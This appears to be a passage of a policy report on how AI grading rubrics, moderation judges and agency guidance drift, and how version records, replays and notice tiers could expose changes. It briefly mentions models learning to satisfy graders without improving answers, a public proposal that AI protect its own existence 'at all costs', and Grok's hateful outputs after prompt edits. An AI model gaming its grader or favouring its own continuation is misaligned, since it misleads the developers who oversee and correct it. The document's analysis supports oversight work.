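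Some specialised moderation models are hard to adapt to a new policy. Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced that list with Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard's F1 score on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24. F1 combines the share of violations a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The general-purpose model that Meta built Llama Guard from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

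### Letting past cases vote

A platform could avoid some of these problems by keeping the policy text out of individual decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built such a system, CaseLaw, at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It handles each new post as follows:

1. A language model called NoteCap summarises the post in a fixed format. It records the main claim, topic and type of expression, and quotes the passages most likely to matter.
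2. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content have similar lists.
3. Software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past posts, each of which has a risk label.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own threshold for this.
5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case meets its threshold, a human moderator decides.

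The number of votes for a label $\ell$ is:

$$n_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau_i]\;\mathbf{1}[y_i = \ell]$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity between past case $i$ and the new post, $\tau_i$ is that case's threshold, and $y_i$ is its current label. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

To change the policy, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. Suppose someone writes a bitter post about a break-up, and nine of the 16 cases meet their thresholds. Five are labelled medium risk and four low risk, so the post counts as medium risk by majority vote. The platform then decides to be more lenient about personal heartbreak, and moderators change two of the five medium-risk cases to low risk, without editing a prompt or retraining a model. The same post now has six votes for low risk and three for medium, so it counts as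 low risk.

To test CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 moderators sorted into four risk levels. The case library came from 40,000 of these posts. The researchers used another 5,000 to set the thresholds and kept the last 5,000 for testing. The revised policy added four exemptions, including one for non-hostile expressions of heartbreak, and changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives recall, the share of posts at each risk level that a method identified correctly, averaged across the four levels:

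| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also receives similar cases | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw adapted well, but it had a large advantage over the prompted model. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in its library had new labels based on human judgments. The prompted model, a mid-sized version of Qwen, had only a description of the policy. The result shows that thousands of up-to-date examples are valuable, but not that examples convey a policy better than a written description does.

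In the Bluesky experiment, which is a closer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 when given the full policy text and 0.59 when given a selection of typical past decisions. Models did worse when the examples were the past violations most similar to the new post, because they flagged too many posts. For instance, a harmless photograph of a statue might appear in the prompt beside ten similar pictures that Bluesky had labelled as nudity. CaseLaw reduces this risk by including safe posts among the cases whose labels count toward the decision.

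### Inspecting precedents and steering with them

A relabelled case is easier to inspect than an edited sentence in a rule. A reviewer can see the post with its old and new labels, and can list the cases whose labels counted toward any verdict. Before a change takes effect, the platform can recompute the verdicts on old posts to see which would change. This check works only if the same post always retrieves the same cases. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the five most similar cases never changed across five runs when NoteCap generated the summaries. When GPT-6.1-sol generated them, the retrieved cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones.

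Relabelling a case also can affect decisions only on posts that resemble it, whereas the sentence that Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy could affect the score of any post.

Thousands of relabelled cases are harder to understand than one sentence. A user can read "personal heartbreak is exempt" and object to it, but can't learn that rule from 8,000 changed labels. A reviewer who samples 100 of them may find each one reasonable and not notice that nearly all of them favour one side of a dispute. Moderators also still need the written policy to decide which labels to change. For example, one of Xiaohongshu's exemptions covers factual discussion of an individual that does not generalise to a whole gender, so moderators have to decide what counts as generalising. Publishing each new rule with the cases that moderators relabelled because of it would help readers check whether the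 labels follow from the rule.

Someone could also covertly steer the system without changing any labels. Lu and colleagues varied the mix of cases while keeping the library at 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. They present this as a reason to keep the library balanced, but an operator who wanted to go easier on a certain kind of insult could exploit the effect by adding hundreds of harmless posts that use similar language. The harmless cases could then outvote the abusive ones, even though every label would be correct.

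Changing thresholds is an even less visible method. If an operator raises the threshold on high-risk cases from 0.80 to 0.90, a new post with a similarity of 0.85 to one of those cases no longer triggers its vote. A log that recorded only label changes would not show the change in threshold.

The library can also drift without anyone intending it. CaseLaw can add posts from its own moderation logs if human reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample, so a batch of 10,000 could pass with about 500 wrong labels. Correct cases would usually outweigh these errors if they were scattered, but if they all concerned one subject, they could determine how the system treats that subject.

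## What the cases share and where agencies and AI developers differ

The seven cases differ most in who could see a change and who could object to it. The table lists the overtime and e-cigarette disputes separately. Researchers made the changes in the first three rows as experiments, so the last three columns of those rows describe what would apply to a developer that made the same change in its own grading.

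| Case | What changed | Channel | Who changed it | Who could see it | Check it passed | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded rubrics | Wording of a rule | Edit to the text | Researchers | The developer | Readers compared the meanings | Nobody outside the company |
| Several AI readers | Which model applied a vague rule | Undefined terms | Researchers | A developer that compared models | None required | Nobody outside the company |
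| New judge version | The model behind the rubric | Replacement of the judge | Vendor or developer | The vendor, and the developer if the name changed | None required | Nobody outside the company |
| Overtime | Official reading of a regulation | Instruction to readers | Labor Department | Everyone | No public comment | Employers, in court |
| E-cigarettes | How the FDA filled in a vague standard | Undefined term, then internal instructions | FDA | Applicants, once rejected | No public comment | Rejected applicants, in court |
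| Knee ratings | Meaning of "slight", "moderate" and "severe" | Instruction in a staff manual | VA headquarters | Readers of the manual | Headquarters' approval | Veterans, on appeal and later directly in court |
| Humanities grants | Test for cancelling a grant | Undefined term in a prompt | A DOGE official | A few officials, until the lawsuit | None | Recipients, in court |
| Content moderation | Policy text, provider's instructions or past labels | Edit or instruction | Platform or provider | Staff with access to the system | Accuracy tests, if any | Users, if the platform accepts appeals |

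The checks concerned a rule's wording, an official's approval or a system's average accuracy. None required anyone to count the decisions that would change.

Being able to see a change in interpretation did not guarantee that the people affected could reverse it. Mortgage lenders could read the Labor Department's new interpretation as soon as it appeared, but they lost in the Supreme Court. The humanities grant recipients won in court, even though they did not know about the ChatGPT prompt when they lost their grants.

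Lawsuits also revealed hidden changes, including the use of ChatGPT on the grants and the FDA's memos on menthol. In the AI experiments, researchers found the changes because they controlled both versions of the rule or the judge. Since litigants and researchers were both looking for problems, the table can't show how often rules drift.

### Why lawmakers struggle to reverse an agency

Political scientists study a related problem called bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves a policy away from the bargain lawmakers struck when they passed a law. It overlaps with interpretive drift, but an agency can depart from a bargain openly, and interpretive drift can also affect a rubric that isn't based on any legislative bargain.

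The best-known theory of the problem dates from 1987. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why Congress can't rely on correcting an agency afterwards. In a simplified example, the House wants to cut pollution by 40%, the Senate by 50% and the President by 80%, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own target. They agree on 60%, but the agency enforces 75%. The House and Senate would like to return to 60%, but the President would veto the bill because 75% is closer to 80%.

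Suppose instead that the agency enforces 90%. All three now want a lower figure, but the President won't accept anything below 70%, which is as far from 80% as the agency's 90% is. The new law will therefore end up between 70% and 80%, even though nobody has changed their mind since agreeing on 60%. The example leaves out Congress's power to override a veto.

McCubbins and colleagues argue that something like this happened to the Clean Air Act. Courts read the 1970 version as requiring the government to prevent significant deterioration in air quality, which the law's supporters had not expected. Congress could not substantially undo that reading, but in 1977 it required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its decisions more clearly. McCubbins and colleagues see these requirements as protection against further surprises.

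On this account, procedure works mainly by preventing an agency from presenting lawmakers with a change it has already made. When an agency must publish a proposal and take comments, the law's supporters have time to organise while the old policy is still in force. Procedure can also favour one side by assigning the burden of proof. Congress, for example, put it on e-cigarette makers rather than the FDA.

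Guidance comes with little of this early warning. VA's measurement rule for knees had governed claims for more than two and a half years before the Federal Circuit held that veterans could challenge it directly.

### Routine inspection and alarms

Lawmakers can look for drift themselves or wait for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared the first approach to police patrols and the second to fire alarms. In a patrol, a committee routinely examines what an agency is doing. With a fire alarm, people the agency has harmed alert a politician, who then investigates.

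Alarms save politicians time and bring more publicity than inspection does. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) observes that Congress has tended to prefer them for such reasons. Inspection can still be useful, though, and Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that scholars have underrated congressional oversight, which significantly affects what agencies do.

Complaints can correct drift only if the people harmed notice the problem and someone can act on what they report. The veterans' association had noticed the problem, and the court could act once it agreed to hear the challenge. But a person using a chatbot trained never to open with a compliment has no reason to suspect that a rubric made it respond that way. Even someone who loses money because of an AI judge may see only the verdict and not the reasoning behind it.

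### Does procedure protect the original bargain?

Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, accepts that the theory explains some of the extra procedures Congress has imposed on particular agencies, but doubts that it explains ordinary notice and comment. He found no sign in the legislative history of the Administrative Procedure Act that Congress adopted the process to help supervise agencies. The process's more obvious purposes were to produce better-informed rules and give the public a say in decisions by unelected officials.

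Notice and comment is also a poor way to protect a particular bargain, because it is open to everyone. A company that lobbied against a pollution law can comment on the resulting regulations as freely as the environmental groups that supported it, and may have more lawyers. If either side complains, the current Congress responds, and its members may dislike the law their predecessors passed.

These objections weaken the claim that procedure favours a law's original supporters. They apply much less to the claim that advance notice exposes a change before it takes effect, and that claim is more relevant to AI rubrics.

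Asimow worried mainly about the cost of rulemaking, and feared that people who took the theory seriously would add still more procedures. By 1994, according to a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, adopting a rule cost the agency about $2 million and took two years, even when it hurried and before any court challenge. Noll replied at the same symposium that he and his colleagues had never been indifferent to such costs.

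California required agencies to go through full rulemaking even for guidance, and to get approval from a separate office. Asimow found that agencies almost stopped issuing guidance lawfully. Some briefed staff orally or sent individual letters of advice that they never turned into general statements. Others issued guidance illegally and hoped nobody would notice, and many left people to guess. Similarly, if a developer required lengthy approval for every rubric edit, staff could leave the rubric untouched and change the judge's other instructions instead.

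### What agencies owe and private developers do not

An agency acts under a statute, must give reasons for its decisions and can be challenged in court. A private developer may write a rubric, decide what it means, choose the judge and train a model on the verdicts without answering to anyone outside the company. Moonshot, for example, used K2 to judge its own answers during training.

He and colleagues point out that developers' rules also lack anything like a legislative history. If an engineer changes "oppose torture" to "not condone torture", a colleague who later wonders whether the edit was meant to allow evasive answers may find no explanation. A court with a similar question about a statute can consult committee reports and earlier drafts, although judges disagree about how much weight to give them.

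Inviting the public to write the rules does not fill this gap. In one Anthropic project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on principles for a model. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, another that it should not be trained on the principles of DEI, and a third that it must protect its own existence "at all costs". The developers filtered out some of the contradictory and harmful proposals. He et al. object that the process lacked safeguards comparable to elections, judicial review and public documentation.

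However, a private company does not necessarily owe the public those safeguards. Bureaucratic drift means departing from someone else's instructions, and a company that changes its own standard for good answers has not disobeyed anyone. A newspaper, for example, may revise its house style without consulting readers. A company has more reason for restraint when outsiders depend on its verdicts or when it has told them which standard it uses.

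AI companies increasingly publish their standards for model behaviour. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from internal policies to public, versioned documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with a published document, but a judge used in training may apply a different rubric.

The theory fits better inside a company. Executives and policy staff decide what they want, and engineers and AI judges carry it out, sometimes imperfectly. Correcting mistakes late is a problem there too, because the next model may already be in training, as it was when OpenAI traced the source of the goblins.

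When a public body uses an AI judge, the law governing that body still applies, as it did to the officials who used ChatGPT on the humanities grants. The important legal difference is therefore between public and private power, whether the judge is a human or an AI.

### Grading the same cases again

A large advantage of AI judges over human officials is that a developer can easily have them decide the same cases again, as He and colleagues did under their original and revised rules. VA could hardly have asked its staff to decide every knee claim twice, once with the millimetre measurements and once without. Staff might also remember their first answers, whereas a developer can give an AI judge each case afresh.

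This could also help political scientists. Since the 1980s, they have built formal models of how institutions influence the interpretation of statutes, but they could rarely test those models by varying the conditions of interpretation across many cases. He and colleagues suggest doing so with panels of AI readers. The results would show how AI models respond to different rules, but would not establish that human judges respond the same way.

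For AI rubrics, routine inspection takes little effort, while the people affected can't be relied on to raise the alarm because they seldom know what the rubric says. But the developer usually employs the inspectors. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the old and new rubrics, suitable cases and access to both versions of the judge. A vendor may have withdrawn the old version, as happened partway through Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring.

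Regrading also doesn't undo training, since a model that has learned a preference from a faulty rubric will keep it after the developer restores the old text. Regrading, like public notice, is most useful before a change takes effect.

### The case for borrowing from law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for using legal ideas in AI development. It proposes designing AI systems to obey suitable laws, interpret unclear instructions with legal methods, and follow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes the person it acts for. For example, an AI assistant authorized to make payments would ask before exceeding its instructions, as a human agent sometimes must.

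Kolt and colleagues' main argument is about legitimacy. In a democracy, people can vote for lawmakers, comment on regulations and challenge decisions in court, whereas companies write most of the rules for AI models with little public involvement. Legal institutions also have long experience applying general rules to unexpected cases. Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a minimum standard, because much lawful conduct is still harmful.

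Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that judges and language models both extend patterns to new cases, judges from precedents and models from training data. When the patterns support more than one answer, both need a further value or principle to choose one. On this view, debates about how judges should interpret the law can help developers decide how models should interpret their instructions.

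Comparing training data to precedent is useful, but precedent does more than supply patterns. It can require a judge to follow a decision she disagrees with, and lawyers can argue about whether an earlier case resembles theirs. Training data influences an AI judge without giving anyone a similar chance to argue. A moderation system that retrieves past cases is closer to precedent, because a reviewer can at least see which cases determined the verdict.

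Giving reasons may not transfer well from agencies to AI judges either. A court reviewing an American agency's decision judges it by the reasons the agency gave, so those reasons constrain the agency. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to justify important decisions too, but acknowledge that current methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable. An AI judge can write a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict, and a developer who relies on that explanation might correct the wrong part of the rubric.

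Proponents of borrowing from law also compare legal institutions at their best with AI development as it is. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that they are describing what lawmaking aims to achieve. The FDA's applicants and the veterans with unstable knees had statutes, published rules and courts, yet many learned the standard actually being applied too late or waited years for a remedy. The papers supporting this approach are also not fully independent of one another, since Caputo and two of He's co-authors helped write the *Legal Alignment* survey.

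Finally, lawmakers write many laws assuming that officials will enforce them only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to break the speed limit in a medical emergency. An AI judge can apply a rule to every case it receives, including cases where a sensible official would have made an exception, such as the emergency CPR instructions that three judges marked down.

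## Notice and version records for rubric changes

An agency can publish a rule change and still leave people unaware of how it will affect them. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and frail elderly people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The department had gone through rulemaking first, but in May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that its notice was inadequate because it did not mention the "specific nature and significance" of the new method, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

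The algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. Most could then receive fewer than 40 hours of care a week, down from limits of 48 or 56. Seven recipients sued in January 2017, claiming the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That average covers only the seven plaintiffs, not all 8,800 people in the programme.

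Griffen first barred the department from reducing the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state supreme court upheld that order in November 2017. In 2018, he barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

### What it cost to correct the notice late

After the 2018 ruling, the department had no method it thought it could lawfully use. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs, argued that nurses could go back to setting the hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal Medicaid official disagreed, writing that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Legal Aid's lawyer replied that nurses had used that discretion before 2016, and that the official was answering a slanted letter from the state.

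Within a week of the ruling, the department adopted the algorithm again through an emergency rule, which needed no public notice and could last up to 120 days, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* (2018). Griffen suspended the emergency rule days later, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt. The department then took public comments and held five hearings on a permanent rule. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October, 21 weeks after imposing it.

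People who needed care waited in the meantime:

| Date in 2018 | New applicants waiting | Annual assessments overdue |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| End of August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| 8 October | Almost 2,400 | More than 2,800 |

In April 2019 the state supreme court voted five to two to overturn the contempt finding. The majority held that the emergency rule had satisfied Griffen's order, while the dissenters thought the department had evaded it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the department had by then replaced the algorithm with another method.

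The backlog is a real drawback of the remedy, but it is a weak argument against giving notice. If the department had explained the algorithm properly before 2016, nurses could have gone on awarding hours while people commented. Instead, it had to stop a system already in use, with no agreed fallback. Notice only gave people a chance to object knowing the relevant facts, and the permanent rule still authorised the same formula.

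A developer that changes a rubric can avoid the Arkansas problem by keeping the old rubric and judge working until the new version has passed its checks. If someone finds a fault, the developer can go back to the old version the same day.

### What a version record should contain

A developer can't give useful notice of a change that nobody wrote down. Suppose a company revises one criterion in a rubric for medical answers. A useful record of the edit might look like this:

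| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rubric text | Old: "explains when to see a doctor". New: "states how soon to see a doctor" |
| Judge | Exact model version, and the full prompt around the rubric |
| Settings | Temperature 0, low reasoning effort, scores from 0 to 10 |
| Examples | Two sample answers in the prompt, one of them new |
| Author and approver | The engineer who wrote the edit and the doctor who approved it |
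| Reason | Judges disagreed about answers that said only "see a doctor if worried" |
| Dates | Proposed on 3 March, in use from 17 March |
| Training runs | The two runs that used labels from the new version |
| Effect | Flips in each direction, by subject |

Some of these fields are easy to overlook. A new sample answer, for example, can change the standard even if the criterion stays the same. If the only failing example is also the only short one, the judge may start to mark down short answers.

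The reason matters most to people who read the record later. Suppose a colleague finds an answer that gives a deadline but no explanation. From the reason in the entry above, she can see that the author wanted to exclude vague advice and probably didn't mean to stop rewarding explanations.

The record needs a list of training runs because restoring the old text doesn't undo training. If the company discovers in May that the criterion rewarded needless alarm, it can use the list to find which models to test and perhaps retrain.

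Staff should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones unchanged. A company that wants to keep the text private can still publish a hash of each version, a short code like those Hong and colleagues used to lock their checklists. If the company later releases the text, anyone can check it against the hash. The hash can't prove that the judge was given that text, so an outsider would still need to see the logs or rerun the judge.

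### Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the judge

Now suppose the company revises its rubric and upgrades its judge in the same week. The share of answers that pass rises from 60% to 61%, which looks like no change worth investigating. To check, the company replays a frozen case set of 1,000 answers with every combination of text and judge:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
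| Old text | 60% | 66% |
| New text | 57% | 61% |

The new text lowers the pass rate by 3 points with the old judge and by 5 with the new one. The new judge raises the pass rate by 6 points under the old text and by 4 under the new one. The stricter rubric and the more lenient judge nearly cancel out, so changing both raises the pass rate by only 1 point.

The effect of the edit therefore depends on which judge reads it. Statisticians call that dependence an interaction, and here it is:

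$$I = 61 - 57 - 66 + 60 = -2$$

Starting from the old version, the text contributes −3 points, the judge +6 and their interaction −2, for the observed total of +1. A company that wants one number for each cause can average the two estimates of each, which gives −4 for the text and +5 for the judge. The interaction is still worth reporting separately because it can point to a word that the two judges interpret differently. For example, if the new text requires "a prompt visit", the old judge may accept "this month" while the new one accepts only "this week".

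An interaction of this size is hard to measure, even with 1,000 cases. Suppose the edit affects 100 cases differently under the two judges, and the new judge is harsher in 60 of them and milder in 40. That produces the interaction of −2 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to just below 0. The company could reasonably conclude that the edit made the rubric stricter, but should be less confident that the new judge made it stricter still.

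The company also has to do the replay while the old judge is still available. If the vendor has withdrawn that model, the company may have saved the model's verdicts under the old text, but it can't get any under the new text. It could then calculate +6 for the judge and −5 for the text, but not the interaction between them.

Pass rates can hide changed verdicts because flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the record should include the individual verdicts under all four combinations. To learn whether the stricter text is better, the company also needs people to label some of the cases. If scores shift between upgrades, it needs repeated checks over time instead of a single replay.

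### What a replay with no flips can rule out

A replay that finds no flips is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of cases. If an edit would flip a share $p$ of all verdicts, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases contain no flips is $(1-p)^n$. The largest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

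The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no flips in 300 cases, the true flip rate could still be about 1%. On a platform that judges a million posts a day, that would be 10,000 changed decisions.

The limit is much looser for any one subject. If only 15 of the 300 cases concern medicine, finding no flips among them is compatible with a flip rate as high as about 18% for medical answers. (The shortcut gives 20% because it runs slightly high for small samples.) An edit that flipped one medical verdict in ten would leave all 15 unchanged about a fifth of the time. A company that wants to rule out a 1% flip rate in medicine needs about 300 medical cases, and about 300 more for law or any other subject it wants to check.

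Even a sample of 300 cases per subject is not quite enough when there are many subjects. If an edit flipped 1% of verdicts in each of ten subjects, the chance that at least one sample showed no flips would be 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 530 cases per subject, or 5,300 in all. Replaying them under all four combinations of text and judge requires 21,200 verdicts, a modest job for an AI judge but more than most government offices could do.

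The rule of three applies only to cases drawn at random from those the judge handles. Hand-picked difficult cases are better at exposing problems, but finding no flips among them gives no estimate of the overall flip rate. A company whose judge is inconsistent on repeat runs will rarely see zero flips, so it has to compare the flip rate after a rubric change with the rate when the same rubric is run twice.

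### How regulators handle changes

In 2019 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) gave agencies sensible advice on keeping records of guidance. It recommended that they give each guidance document an identification number, mark those they have revised or withdrawn, and show when each took effect and when it ended. It also recommended linking withdrawn documents to their successors and alerting the public to changes, for example through an email list.

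If VA had kept its staff manual this way, a veteran could have seen that the millimetre rule for unstable knees took effect in April 2018 and ended in January 2021, but not how many ratings it changed. ACUS did not ask agencies to estimate such effects, and they could seldom have done so. AI developers can, so they have less excuse for publishing a new text without an estimate of its effects.

The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device that uses AI can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

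Such plans have to be narrow to be useful. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices called for "only a few, specific modifications" that a company could test, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, by the law firm King & Spalding. A plan to "improve the rubric as needed" would allow any change. Staff could instead plan to adopt the vendor's next minor release of the judge if it changes no more than 1% of verdicts in any subject, which would give them a clear test and spare them an approval process for every upgrade.

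An update can go as planned and still cause problems in other systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it as planned, and it becomes more accurate. But the second system was tuned to the old scores, so its alarms may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Updating an AI judge whose scores are used to train another model could cause a similar problem, so a replay should also cover whatever uses the judge's verdicts.

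### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for when a change to a "high-risk" system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, makes it count as a new one. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the Act's original text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn after its release do not require one if the provider specified them in advance.

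This test depends on effects, so a very small edit could in principle meet it. CERRE gives the example of a human resources department that uses the vendor's settings to adjust the weights for ranking candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. No code or training data has changed, yet different people get interviews. In another example, the vendor replaces the language model with a newer version. Neither case has a clear answer under the Act, and CERRE wants official guidance with criteria and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or advised on the series that includes CERRE's paper. Predictable thresholds would suit those companies, but would also help applicants.

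A provider that describes its system broadly in the first assessment can later treat more changes as planned. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so a new assessment creates a new record but may not add a second opinion.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety laws. Systems on the market before a cut-off date can stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives their providers a reason to describe a change as minor. The rules cover systems with a high-risk use, so a rubric for training a general chatbot would normally fall outside them.

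### Which texts AI companies publish

Public records of AI companies' rules are most complete for documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec in dated versions, so a reader can compare any two. Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer constitution. Anthropic's two texts differ so much in form that a line-by-line comparison reveals little about any single change, though the newer one includes more of the company's reasoning.

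Some companies also publish system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. These prompts can change quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses Anthropic's published prompts to trace a change in Claude's rules for fiction. One prompt allowed sexual or violent themes within limits, and another from some months later prohibited graphic sexual or violent content.

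xAI began publishing prompts for its chatbot Grok after Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt, as it had for another incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The person who made the edit had bypassed the company's existing review process. xAI promised stricter checks and said it would post its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported.

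Two months later Grok produced racist and hateful posts, and xAI again blamed unauthorised changes to the prompt. This time outsiders could easily follow the repairs in the published history. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a sentence allowing much the same thing. On 15 July it told Grok to reach its own conclusions and not to rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Publishing the prompt did not prevent the incident, and it can't show how an edit will change a model's behaviour. Neumann and colleagues warn, in their review of prompt governance, that regulators who inspect only the text may get a "false sense of control".

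Companies have disclosed less about the rubrics they use in training. Some of these rubrics are public, at least in part, such as Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude and the rules Moonshot printed for K2. But these disclosures aren't version records, because an outsider can't use them to find out which text and which judge produced the labels for a particular training run, or what changed before the next one.

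### Gaming, trade secrets and delay

Companies have reasons to keep rubrics private. A spammer who knows the exact wording of a moderation rule can write posts that stay just within it. A published training rubric may end up in the training data of later models, which could learn to satisfy the grader without improving their answers. A model can satisfy a criterion that rewards the correct dose only by giving that dose, so the risk comes mainly from criteria that are easy to game, such as confident phrasing, and these are poor criteria even when secret.

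The frozen case set needs more protection than the rubric. An engineer who knows the cases could adjust an edit until it changed no verdicts in the set but still changed verdicts on other cases. This is a practical concern, because harmful edits passed a benchmark check in Ding and colleagues' experiments. A company can reduce the risk by having one team write the edits and another keep the cases, and by adding a fresh random sample to every replay.

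Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a rubric's text than to withhold notice that the rubric has changed. Neumann and colleagues list the usual arguments for keeping system prompts confidential, including protecting proprietary methods and making it harder for users to manipulate the model. The manipulation argument is weaker for a judge that works only during training, because users have no direct contact with it. Competitors could still copy a good rubric, but a notice would give them little to copy. A company could announce, for example, that it now grades medical answers more strictly and that 4% of sampled verdicts changed from pass to fail.

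Delay is the most serious drawback of a notice requirement when the rule protects people. A platform that discovers a new scam shouldn't have to wait weeks before removing it. A developer could be allowed to make urgent edits immediately. Each edit would expire after a fixed period unless it went through the normal process. Arkansas had a provision like this, with a sensible 120-day limit. The dispute there arose because the department used the provision to restore a rule that a court had just blocked.

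Too much notice can also defeat its purpose. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study cases where people who rely on an AI system can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. They argue that disclosing every update would overload users. A doctor in an emergency department won't read a list of software changes, but she needs to know if a warning she has learned to trust now means something else. They propose disclosing a change once it passes a threshold of practical importance, which can differ between groups of users. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave the thresholds to be justified case by case.

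### Tiers based on changed verdicts

For rubrics, flips provide a natural threshold. The length of an edit does not, because moving one irrelevant exception can change many verdicts and a long rewrite may change almost none. A company could sort its changes like this, counting only flips beyond those in a plain repeat:

| Tier | Effect on verdicts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Under 1% flip in every subject | Adds an entry to the version record |
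| Notable | 1–5% flip in some subject | Also publishes the reason and the flips by direction |
| Major | Over 5% flip in some subject | Also gives notice in advance and keeps the old version running while people respond |
| Urgent | Any, if waiting would cause harm | Acts at once, but the edit expires after 30 days unless it goes through its proper tier |

These percentages are illustrative. A rubric that decides who gets a job interview needs lower thresholds than one that grades the tone of a chatbot's jokes. For a moderation system, the company should count changes as a share of removals, because most posts break no rules.

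The same tiers should apply to changes of judge and changes of text. In the two-by-two replay, the pass rate rose by only one point when both changed, which would look routine. But the new text alone lowered it by 3 points, and the new judge alone raised it by 6. At least 6% of verdicts must have flipped when only the judge changed, so if the repeat runs were stable, the upgrade would count as major and the company would have to announce it.

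A company could stay below the thresholds by dividing a large change into small ones. Ten edits that each flip 0.8% of verdicts from pass to fail would all be routine, yet together they could flip 8%. To prevent this, each replay should compare the new version with the last one the company announced rather than last week's. The second edit would then require a published explanation, and the seventh, which brings the total to 5.6%, would require the same advance notice as a single large change.

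## Review of rubrics and standing to challenge them

A version record can show that an edit changed 6% of the verdicts on medical answers, but someone still has to decide whether those changes were right. If the company's reviewer decides wrongly, other people need a way to object.

### What a reviewer should ask about a change

If the company has published a principle for its models, the reviewer should check whether the edited rubric still fits it. For example, a rubric that now requires only that answers "not condone" torture is weaker than a principle that the model should oppose cruelty. If the company decides that the principle was too demanding, it should amend the principle openly.

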